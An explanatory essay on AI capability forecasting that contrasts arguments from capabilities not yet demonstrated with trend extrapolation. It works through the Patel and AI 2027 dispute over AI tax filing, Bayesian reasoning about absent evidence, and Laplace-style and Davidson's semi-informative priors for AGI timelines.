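# Weighing capabilities not yet demonstrated against trend extrapolation

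## The two arguments and the terms they use

Technology forecasters try to estimate when machines will be able to do something they cannot do yet. They use two kinds of evidence. Demonstrated capability is what people have seen a system do under stated conditions, such as a given task, reliability and cost. Trend extrapolation extends a measured rate of progress forward to estimate when progress will reach a stated level. The two often conflict, with the measured trend heading towards a capability that nobody has demonstrated. Forecasters must then decide how much the missing demonstration should count. They face this question with technologies as different as board game programs and power stations, and much of the current argument about AI is about this question.

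### A disagreement about tax returns

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, discussed what AI systems still could not do. One example was handling a small business's tax return from start to finish, which included chasing receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling in the form and submitting it. Patel put even odds on AI doing all this by 2028 as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He thought the systems that could operate a computer were pretty bad at it. They had little recorded computer use to learn from, and a system might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the task right. He put even odds on AI having a broader ability, learning on the job as a human employee does, by 2032, because he saw no obvious way to build it into existing models.

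One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to the essay, and the reply leaned on a curve. The curve comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. As Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains, METR rates the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert would take over it, and calls that time the "time horizon". The horizons of successive AI models had been growing exponentially. The reply matched Patel's tax return, roughly, with a milestone in AI programming that its writer expected in early 2028. Perhaps the match was too rough, the writer conceded, and the programming milestone called for month-long tasks where the tax return called for week-long ones. But at the growth rates the writer expected, that difference came to less than a year. (A working month is about four working weeks, so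 the gap is two doublings, and "less than a year" holds if the horizon doubles in under six months.)

The two forecasts were close on tax returns but four years apart on learning on the job. The *AI 2027* writer expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would by then be speeding up AI research.

The argument from the missing demonstration, in its barest form, goes like this:

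1. No system has yet done the task.
2. If the capability were only a few years off, someone would probably have shown it by now, or shown something close to it.
3. So the capability is probably more than a few years off.

The argument from the trend needs one more premise:

1. Some measure of progress has been rising at a steady rate.
2. The capability will be present once the measure reaches a certain level.
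3. The measure will go on rising at about the same rate until it gets there.
4. So the capability will arrive at about the date when the extended line crosses that level.

Both sides usually accept both opening premises and disagree about the rest. Patel's argument is much stronger than the three lines above because he named an ingredient he thought the models lacked, rather than only noting that an ability had not appeared. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Patel, disputed this point. He thinks AI systems already learn in something like the human way but do it worse, because they check their own work less robustly and learn less from each example, and that both weaknesses are shrinking. The missing ability would then have a rising trend of its own. If Patel is right, the METR curve could rise for years and still provide little evidence about learning on the job.

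### What "arrival" means

People who argue about when a capability will arrive may mean any of three events. The earliest is usually a first success, when some system does the task once, perhaps with its builders standing by. Another is a dependable service, which does the task whenever a customer asks, at a tolerable cost and error rate. The third is wide use, when many people or firms have taken it up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan similarly distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. His example of an invention is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The corresponding innovation is a product, the AI code editor, and diffusion begins when individuals use AI to make simple apps.

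The tax dispute shows how easily the meanings get confused. Patel's essay disputed a forecast he attributed to Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that by the end of 2026 an AI would do a user's taxes when told to. They had been more guarded shortly before, when Patel asked them about taxes in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Asked about May 2026, Bricken answered, "If you ask it to do your taxes, it'll do your taxes." Douglas did not expect a high degree of trust by then and thought the system might well miss something. His answer for the end of 2026 depended on somebody at one of the labs caring enough to train for it. Bricken was talking about a first success and Patel about a dependable service, which explains a good part of their disagreement.

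What followed was mixed in this way. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex*, by Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues (2026), describes Tax AI, which processed 7,000 returns for a network of American accounting firms in the 2026 tax season. At launch, only a quarter of its returns had at least 75% of their fields right. Six weeks later 86% did, and the developers reported accuracy of up to 97%. Accountants still uploaded the documents, reviewed the drafts and approved the filings. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) divides tax filing into collecting documents, entering the information and calculating the return. Tax AI had taken over much of the second step, while Patel's list had mostly emphasized the first. In October 2026 the tax software CCH Axcess also added AI preparation of returns. O'Bannon (2026), in *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation*, describes the result as a starting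 point for professionals to review.

AI came into wide use before it was dependable. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports a survey in which 26% of American workers planned to use AI to help with their taxes, up from 11% a year earlier. It also cites tax experts who complained of misread digits and bad advice, and a university study in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two-thirds of the time.

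Some forecasts concern when a task becomes feasible, which can be even earlier than the first success. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when various tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Douglas told Patel that autonomous tax work was the kind of problem one person-month of effort would solve. If he was right, it was already feasible in the survey's sense, even though no one had demonstrated it.

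The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. The same survey asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. Yet the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap.

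Differences in wording don't explain all of the disagreement, though. In *AI Timelines*, three forecasters who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject estimated how long it would be before 99% of fully remote jobs could be automated. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years.

### Threshold, precursor, lead time and hazard rate

A threshold is the level on a measure at which a capability is present. METR's headline time horizon, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) describe it, marks the difficulty of tasks that a model completes half the time. Preparing Patel's tax return dependably requires a much higher success rate. A forecaster who wants the date of a dependable service therefore has to set the threshold well beyond the obvious guess of one week on METR's curve, or use a curve for a stricter success rate.

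A precursor is a weaker or partial result that would normally appear before the full capability, and the lead time is the time between the first visible precursor and the full capability. Patel used both ideas without naming them. He compared the computer-using systems of 2025 to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and systems that could prepare a small business's taxes to GPT-4, its much more capable successor, which came four years later. He also expected labs to release a broken early version of learning at work well before anyone solved the problem, which would give "lots of heads up". *AI 2027* also predicts a clumsy early version, which appears in early 2027 and gives way to something better by the middle of the year. Both therefore expected a precursor, but they disagreed about the lead time. If the lead time is only a few months, the full capability could arrive next year even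 if no precursor is visible today.

The hazard rate is the chance that a capability arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. If the rate is a constant 10% a year, the chance of arrival within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the chance for the next year is still 10% after a year without arrival. Few people expect the rate for AI to be constant. Patel expects the yearly chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can) to fall sharply after 2030, because the computing power used for training has more than quadrupled each year and developers cannot sustain that growth. On his view, if it has not arrived by the end of 2030, it could take much longer.

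### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a standard way of combining what a forecaster believed beforehand with a new observation, and an absence is an observation like any other. University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes’ rule* gives the version that is easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against a rival before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

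Suppose a man walks past a friend's house and wonders whether she is at home. Knowing her habits, he puts the odds at 3 to 1 that she is, a 75% chance. Then he notices that the windows are dark, as they always are when she is out. At nine in the evening, they are dark perhaps one time in ten when she is in, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.1. The posterior odds are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to 1, and the chance that she is in drops to 23%. At noon, she hardly ever has a light on, so the windows are dark nine times in ten even when she is in. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, the posterior odds are 2.7 to 1, and the same observation lowers the chance only to 73%.

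For a technology, the hypotheses might be "it arrives within five years" and "it does not", and the missing demonstration corresponds to the dark windows. The premise that someone would probably have shown the capability by now is a claim about the likelihood ratio, and it can be true of some technologies but not others. The trend enters the same calculation, either through the prior odds or as a further observation with its own likelihood ratio. The forecaster must avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, if a benchmark score is low because systems cannot do the task, it adds little to the evidence from the missing demonstration.

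### Empiricists and extrapolators

Samuel Hammond named the two camps in *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Empiricists start from what systems do now, and extrapolators start from where the trend leads. Hammond clearly favors the extrapolators. He likens people who shrugged at ChatGPT in 2022 to beachgoers who carry on as before after the sea has drawn back ahead of a tsunami. He also criticizes Ge and colleagues, who argued in February 2026 that growth in time horizons followed an S-curve and was about to flatten. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and Hammond counts those models as a refutation. Ge and colleagues are a slightly odd example for his labels, because they were also extending a trend, but with a different curve.

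Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, divides forecasters differently, into those who project from past capabilities and their rate of change and those who reason from the difficulty of the task itself: how much computation the human brain needs for it, how much training data exists, and how many resources it takes to tell a system whether it succeeded. Erdil favours the second approach for tasks that AI cannot yet do. Yet he also gave the 40-year estimate in *AI Timelines*, so a forecaster's choice of method does not determine whether the predicted dates are early or late.

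Go, protein folding, driverless taxis and fusion power are good tests of the two arguments because in each case people could point to both a missing capability and measured progress, and because the outcomes differed so much. The four cases can show how each argument goes wrong, but not how often, because they are well-known examples rather than a random sample.

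## When not having seen a capability counts against its near arrival

People who trust the trend can respond to a missing demonstration by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, a slogan also popular outside technology. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defense secretary, who used it in 2002 when United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens also cites a case where absence is evidence, the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does not bark at an intruder and Holmes concludes that the dog knew him.

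### Why an absence must count for something

As a point of logic, the slogan is true. Nobody can deduce that a capability is far away from the fact that no one has shown it. As a point about probability it is false, and the proof is short. Let N be "the capability arrives within three years" and let E be "a precursor has appeared by now". Suppose that seeing a precursor would raise the probability of N. Then a precursor must be more probable if N is true than if it is false:

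P(E | N) > P(E | not N)

Under either hypothesis a precursor has appeared or it has not, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

P(no E | N) < P(no E | not N)

The likelihood ratio for a missing precursor is therefore below 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds of near arrival must fall. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": if a test could count in favor of a hypothesis, it must also be able to count against it. A forecaster who would have taken a precursor this year as a sign that the capability was close must treat its absence as at least some evidence against near arrival.

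The proof gives the direction of the change and leaves its size open. Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on reasoning, points out that the probability before looking is a weighted mix of the probability after a sighting and the probability after none. Rearranging that gives an exact rule:

fall if no precursor appears = rise if one appears × P(E) ÷ P(no E)

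If seeing a precursor would raise a forecaster's probability of near arrival by 40 percentage points, and the forecaster gave it a 10% chance of appearing, its absence must lower that probability by 40 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 4 points. At a 30% chance, the fall would be about 17 points.

All this assumes that somebody has looked for the capability. As Stephens notes, a man who never leaves his cabin sees no bear tracks whether or not a bear has come by, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he learns nothing from their absence. The rule is also harder to apply to a complaint such as "nobody has given me a good reason to expect this by 2030, so I don't". The philosophers Eva and Hartmann observe that standard Bayesian theory has no canonical way of updating on an absence of relevant evidence. The forecaster first has to turn the complaint into an observation by asking how likely a good reason would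 be to have turned up by now if one existed.

### How much it counts

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, say that the textbook examples of arguing from ignorance are weak rather than unsound. The same kind of argument can also be very strong.

A forecaster gives a capability a 20% chance of arriving within three years. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what the forecaster knows, arrival is near in 200 and far off in 800. Precursors are missing in 760 (95%) of the worlds where arrival is far off. In the other 40, someone has shown a promising early version that won't lead to the capability for a long time. The forecaster then looks for a precursor and finds none.

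Suppose first that precursors are missing in only 2% of near-arrival worlds, or 4 out of 200. Arrival is then near in 4 of the 764 worlds without a precursor, so the chance falls from 20% to about 0.5%. Suppose instead that precursors are missing in 70% of near-arrival worlds, or 140 out of 200. Arrival is then near in 140 of the 900 worlds without a precursor, and the chance falls only to about 16%. Two people who start from the same 20% and see no precursors can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about thirty.

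| Near-arrival worlds in which precursors are missing | Chance of near arrival if none has appeared | Chance of near arrival if one has |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 30% | 7% | 78% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 70% | 16% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the 70% row, a precursor would triple the chance, while its absence lowers it by only about a fifth. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, relied on this kind of asymmetry in a 2009 paper on the fossil record. Creationists cite missing intermediate forms as evidence that two species had no common ancestor. Sober granted that the gaps count as evidence, for the reason just proved. According to Strevens, Sober thinks the slogan is defensible only if it means that absence is usually very weak evidence. Few animals become fossils and diggers find few of those, so a gap is likely whether or not the two species had a common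 ancestor.

In *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, Nunley accepts common ancestry but thinks Sober overlooked the most serious challenge from the fossil record, which concerns gradualist versions of the hypothesis. Similarly, seeing no sign of a capability counts more against a forecast that it will arrive through many small, visible steps than against a forecast that it will arrive in one jump.

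Strevens agrees with Sober that failing to find a fossil of an intermediate form is evidence against the form's existence, but doubts that anyone can agree on how strong that evidence is. If the form never existed, an expedition is certain not to find its fossil. If it did exist, the chance of finding nothing depends on where the animal lived, what ate it and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and researchers will disagree about all of these. Finding a fossil would settle the question whatever the probabilities were. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether the form never existed or they have not looked hard enough. Strevens offers this as a reading of what statisticians mean by the slogan, and he concedes that it leads to a rather extreme doctrine, that a fruitless search never counts as scientific evidence unless the searchers have looked everywhere.

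The example has the same structure. Few people would dispute the 95%, and it hardly matters if they do, because the true figure cannot exceed 100%. Nearly all the disagreement is about the figure for worlds where the capability is near, which sensible people could put at 2% or 70%. A forecaster can go beyond intuition by breaking that figure into parts and investigating each one.

### Four questions that fix the strength of an absence

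When a capability is near, outsiders will have seen a precursor only if somebody is seriously trying to build it, the work has already produced a partial result, news of that result has got out, and the measure outsiders watch responds to partial results. The chance of a visible precursor is the product of the chances of these four conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. If a forecaster is 90% sure of each, the product is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Precursors would then be missing in 34% of the cases where arrival is near, and the 20% in the example would fall only to about 8%. The forecaster would have to be about 99.5% sure of each condition to reduce the missing share to 2%.

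Not having seen a capability counts for little against its near arrival unless people have seriously attempted it with adequate resources. If nobody has ever swum across a lake, even though trained swimmers set out every summer with support boats and turn back halfway, the lake is probably too cold or too wide for next summer's swimmers as well. How quickly such failures add up as evidence depends on how one counts them. But if everybody takes the ferry and only children on holiday have tried to swim, the lack of a crossing is almost no evidence about the lake. Strevens makes a similar exception for an expedition whose truck breaks down on the way to the fossil fields.

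If Douglas was right that automating tax returns needed only a person-month of work, the lack of an AI that filed taxes in 2025 mostly showed that nobody had yet done that work. Similarly, an AI model may fail a test because the testers didn't try very hard to make it succeed. But a capability that nobody is working on will not arrive until somebody starts, and a forecaster should allow for that in the prior.

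Not having seen a capability counts against its near arrival to the extent that signs of it would appear in advance. Tomatoes change color days before they are ripe, so a gardener who sees only hard green ones can rule out having ripe ones tomorrow. A hen's egg takes three weeks to hatch, but the first crack usually appears only about a day before the chick comes out, so a farmer who sees an uncracked shell learns very little about whether the chick will be out the day after tomorrow.

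The lead time between the first precursor and the capability determines how likely the precursor is to be missing today if the capability will arrive within three years. Suppose that arrival is equally likely at any moment in that period, and that the precursor always appears L years ahead. The precursor is then visible today only if arrival is less than L years away, so the probability that it is missing is 1 − L/3. With a lead time of eleven months, that probability is about 70%. For it to be as low as 2%, the lead time has to be almost three years.

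This quantifies the disagreement between Patel and *AI 2027* about lead times. Patel's four-year lead time is longer than the three-year window, so a capability due within the window should already have a visible precursor, and the lack of one is close to decisive evidence against near arrival. With a four-month lead time, which is nearer to *AI 2027*, the precursor would still be missing in 89% of cases where the capability arrives within the window, so its absence lowers an initial 20% probability of near arrival only to 19%.

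*Would outsiders be told?* A woman whose friends say nothing about her birthday can't tell from their silence whether they are planning a surprise party or have forgotten. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher of testimony, has studied when it is reasonable to think "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions. A source must exist, cover the subject reliably, have had enough time to report, and have stayed silent, and the listener must be in a position to notice a report. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, adds that this reasoning works for large matters of public interest and fails for esoteric ones. He could not assume that he would have heard if scientists had changed their minds about the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. The precursors of a capability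 are often esoteric too, and interest only the people who know what they might lead to.

In January 1906, *Scientific American*'s editors made this argument about the Wright brothers and were wrong. The brothers had written to a French officer that they had flown almost 39 kilometers the previous October. The editors replied in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (1906) that it was incredible that such flights could take place near a fairly large town like Dayton, Ohio, without the American reporter finding out, since he "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face". *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (Van Hare, 2016) reprints much of the article.

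The flights were real, and by the brothers' count they had made 160 in three years. In April the same editors explained the secrecy in Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906). The Wrights had no patent yet, were trying to sell the machine to the French government, and did not want to disclose anything about it. Van Hare adds that American reporters had ignored the Wrights' claims as preposterous. So the inventors had a motive for silence, and the press was not covering the subject reliably. By April the editors had also sent questions to seventeen witnesses whom the brothers had named, and eleven had replied.

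*Does the measure register partial progress?* A high jumper who trains with the bar fixed at two meters and records only whether she clears it could improve from 1.60 to 1.95 meters over two years and still record only failures. Her record would look the same if she had not improved at all. A benchmark on which every AI system scores near zero has this defect, which researchers call a floor effect. The accuracy of Tax AI, a system that prepared returns for accounting firms, rose steeply in its first six weeks, but a count of returns filed without an accountant's review would have stayed at zero throughout.

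### The objection that progress may be hidden

A forecaster can always reply that the precursors exist but are hidden, perhaps because a company is keeping its results secret or a government has classified them. If that reply needed no evidence, no absence would count against any forecast, whatever the theorem implies.

The reply works in one of Stephens's examples. A friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin with him, so clean snow is no evidence that the bears have stayed away. But Stephens already knows that his friend is there and covers tracks. Someone who finds the snow clean and only then supposes that there is such a friend has a much weaker case.

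Suppose again that precursors would be missing in only 2% of near-arrival worlds if everyone worked in the open, and that secrecy would hide them completely. To keep the chance of near arrival at 16% after finding none, a forecaster must have believed before looking that developers would hide their progress in about 69% of near-arrival worlds. That is a large claim and needs reasons. A forecaster who had put that share at 10% would end up with a 3% chance of near arrival.

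In that last case, the probability that arrival is near and someone is hiding it rises slightly, from 2% to 2.6%, even though the total probability of near arrival falls from 20% to 3%. People can easily notice the small rise and miss the large fall. Read the Sequences gives the example of Earl Warren, later governor of California, who testified about Japanese-Americans at a congressional hearing in February 1942. When someone pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested to him that they were waiting for a coordinated strike. The lack of sabotage did make waiting saboteurs more likely relative to active ones, but it was at least as probable if there were no saboteurs at all, so it should have made him less worried overall.

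Sometimes there is separate evidence that work is being hidden. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to say so. His conclusion was correct. Flerov was also reasoning from an absence, but secrecy would explain why articles on a subject physicists had been writing about disappeared, and a lack of progress would not.

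The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how to weigh a failure to detect a signal. Two ships listened for a month for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. French investigators later asked statisticians where the wreck probably lay. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, estimated a 77% chance that the ships would have picked up at least one beacon if they had passed within range. They therefore multiplied the probability of every place along the ships' tracks by 0.23.

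The team had already allowed for the chance that the crash had destroyed the beacons. Based on earlier accidents, they gave a single beacon an 80% chance of surviving, and their figures imply about a 16% chance that neither did. So if the wreck did lie along the tracks, the silence raised the chance that both beacons were dead from 16% to 16/23, or about 70%. Sonar searches of other areas also found nothing. The team doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. In April 2011 searchers found the wreck within a week, in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a charged battery, it gave no signal.

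The dead beacons were a reasonable explanation because the team could say how the signal had been lost and how often that happens. Stone and colleagues think they should also have put beacon failure and the wreck's location into one calculation, so that each failed search would have changed the probability of both. The case is not typical. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) notes that if the beacons had worked, the ships would very probably have found the wreck and nobody would have called in the statisticians.

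Claims that a laboratory is hiding a capability also become less plausible the longer nothing comes out. Such secrets are hard to keep because employees change jobs, competitors make the same discovery, and the owners eventually want to sell something. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a laboratory has a hidden capability, and that such a secret has a 50% chance of surviving each year. Nothing would come out if no laboratory had the capability, so each year without a disclosure halves the odds that one does. After three years the odds have fallen from 1:9 to 1:72, and the 10% has become 1.4%. Someone who thinks this secret is unusually well kept and could last ten years should have started below 10%, because secrets that last ten years are rarer than secrets that last one.

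## What a long run of failed attempts implies

Suppose swimmers have tried to cross a lake every summer for nine years and have always turned back. Their record doesn't make the chance of a crossing next summer zero, because by that reasoning nothing could ever happen for the first time. A forecaster needs a rule for how much each failure should lower the estimate.

### Laplace's rule of succession

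The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known rule. He asked how probable another sunrise is to someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days. The same method works for a run of failures. It assumes that every attempt, or trial, has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The answer needs no calculus. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and mark p at a random point on it. A trial with chance p of success is like throwing a dart at a random point on the same line and counting a success if it lands to the left of p. After n failures, all n darts have landed to the right, so p is the leftmost of n + 1 random points. The next dart is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the new order, and it succeeds only if it takes the leftmost one. Therefore:

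chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Now throw m more darts. At least one succeeds if the leftmost of all n + 1 + m points is a new dart, and m of the points are new:

chance of success within the next m trials = m ÷ (n + 1 + m)

This reaches 50% when m = n + 1, so the median further wait is one trial longer than the run of failures so far. After nine failed summers, the chance of a crossing next summer is 1 in 11, and an even chance of a crossing takes ten more summers. (The average wait is infinite, because p might be extremely close to zero, so the median is the more useful figure.)

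### Sixty-four years without artificial general intelligence

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a human doing the same work. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually thought to have begun, and who then learned each year only how much work and computing power had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what that person should have believed about AGI at the start of 2021.

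If each year is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 65/81 chance that the next 16 years would all be failures too, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

Davidson thinks a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 is much too high. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives every first trial a 50% chance. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. It would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. By 2020 the length hardly mattered (monthly trials give 192/961, still 20%, by 2036), but the overly optimistic starting point still raised the estimate.

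Laplace's rule leaves out every reason to doubt that something will happen next year except that it hasn't happened so far. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. By Laplace's rule, it should stand for about another month. People expect it to stand much longer because they know how long other buildings last.

### Davidson's four inputs

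Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule had fixed or left unstated.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first trial. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the forecaster's estimate falls from there as failures accumulate. The name comes from Laplace's rule, which can be read as the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, explains the imaginary pair as a way to express that either outcome is possible. The remaining inputs are the start date, before which failures tell the forecaster very little, and the definition of a trial.

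If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, then after n real failures:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (X + n/v)

Suppose the probability of success on the first trial is 1/100. After 50 failures, the probability of success on the next trial falls to 1/105 with 10 virtual successes, 1/150 with 1, and 1/600 with 0.1. Davidson thought the drop was too small with 10 virtual successes and too large with 0.1. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

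With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). When m of these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (X − 1 + n)/(X − 1 + n + m). So:

chance of success within the next m trials = m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m)

Setting X = 2 gives Laplace's rule. Before any failures, the chance of success within the first X − 1 trials is 50%, so choosing X amounts to guessing how long the project will take.

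To choose X for AGI, Davidson looked at how long other difficult things had taken. He listed eleven major successes of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out the failures, he gave AGI only a 25% chance within its first century, which makes X about 300. Notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that he thought they implied a first-trial probability of at most 1/130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. (Epoch AI gives his figure as 4%, but that is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it.)

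The choice of start date matters less when years are weighted by their technological progress. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so one could start counting failed years in 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting all those years equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age was much less of an attempt at AGI than 1990 was. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only about 139 trials, and the chance was 5%.

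### Why 64 failures change so little

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success within 16 years was 16/315 (5.1%) at the start in 1956 and is 16/379 (4.2%) after 64 failures. Under Laplace's prior, the same failures lower the chance from 94% to 20%.

Failures, like any other absence, count as evidence to the extent that they were unexpected. A forecaster who starts from a 1/300 chance of success gives an 82% chance to 64 failures in a row, so they are roughly what that forecaster expected. A forecaster who starts from Laplace's prior gives the same run a 1 in 65 chance. Starting from 1/300 is equivalent to starting from Laplace's prior and then seeing 298 failures, so 64 more make little difference.

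| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 straight failures | Chance of success within 16 years, at the outset | Chance of success within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 98% | 0.53% | 0.52% |

Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. In his models, that failure tends to rule out chances above about 15% by 2036, but it cannot justify a chance below 5%. An estimate of 1% would depend almost entirely on having believed, before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take many centuries. The same applies to other technologies that people expected to be hard, which is a reason not to dismiss fusion power merely because its promised date keeps being pushed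 back.

A skeptic about AGI may still have good grounds for a very low estimate, such as a missing precursor or a known obstacle. But these are separate arguments that need evidence beyond the number of years that have passed.

### What counts as a trial

Counting in years treats 1957, when very few people worked on AI, as equal to 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. He chose percentages because giving each researcher-year the same chance of success would, in an exponentially growing field, put nearly all the probability within about twenty years, and he saw no basis for such a precise forecast. Percentages also fit a common economic model of research, in which each 1% increase in total effort raises the level of technology by a constant percentage.

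The number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson took this rate as typical and assumed his calendar-year estimates were right for a field growing at that rate. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which makes each year of it worth about 2.5 typical years. The 64 failures then become about 159, and the next 16 years become about 40 trials. With X = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, nearly double the previous figure.

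The chance goes up even though the number of failures has more than doubled, because a forecaster who expected a long project learns little from the extra failures. The extra opportunities therefore raise the chance almost as much as they would have without those failures. Under Laplace's prior, the extra failures would cancel out the extra opportunities and leave the chance at 20%.

In Davidson's third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He estimated that the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. He considered two levels of spending on the largest project by then, $100 million and $100 billion. His central estimate with this definition was 15%.

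Part of that increase comes from counting attempts from a later start date, a choice that matters a good deal here. Davidson gave half the weight to versions in which serious attempts began only when developers could use about as much computation on one system as a human brain performs in two weeks. On that view, very few trials had failed by 2020, because work in earlier decades doesn't count as a serious attempt.

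| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Even the third definition differs from extending a trend to a threshold, because every 1% increase in computing power has the same chance of success, no matter how much developers already have.

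### Allowing for the impossible

In all these models, AGI eventually arrives if people keep trying. Davidson therefore added the possibility that nobody can ever build it, and took a weighted average. For his central estimate, he initially gave 30% of the weight to each of the three definitions of a trial and 10% to impossibility. He then shifted weight towards the models that had assigned the highest probability to the failures up to 2020. The weighted average was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

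The answer was 1% with pessimistic choices, including a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, no weight on computing power, and a 20% weight on impossibility. It was 18% with optimistic choices, including a first-trial probability of 1/100, most of the weight on late start dates, and rapid growth in research and spending.

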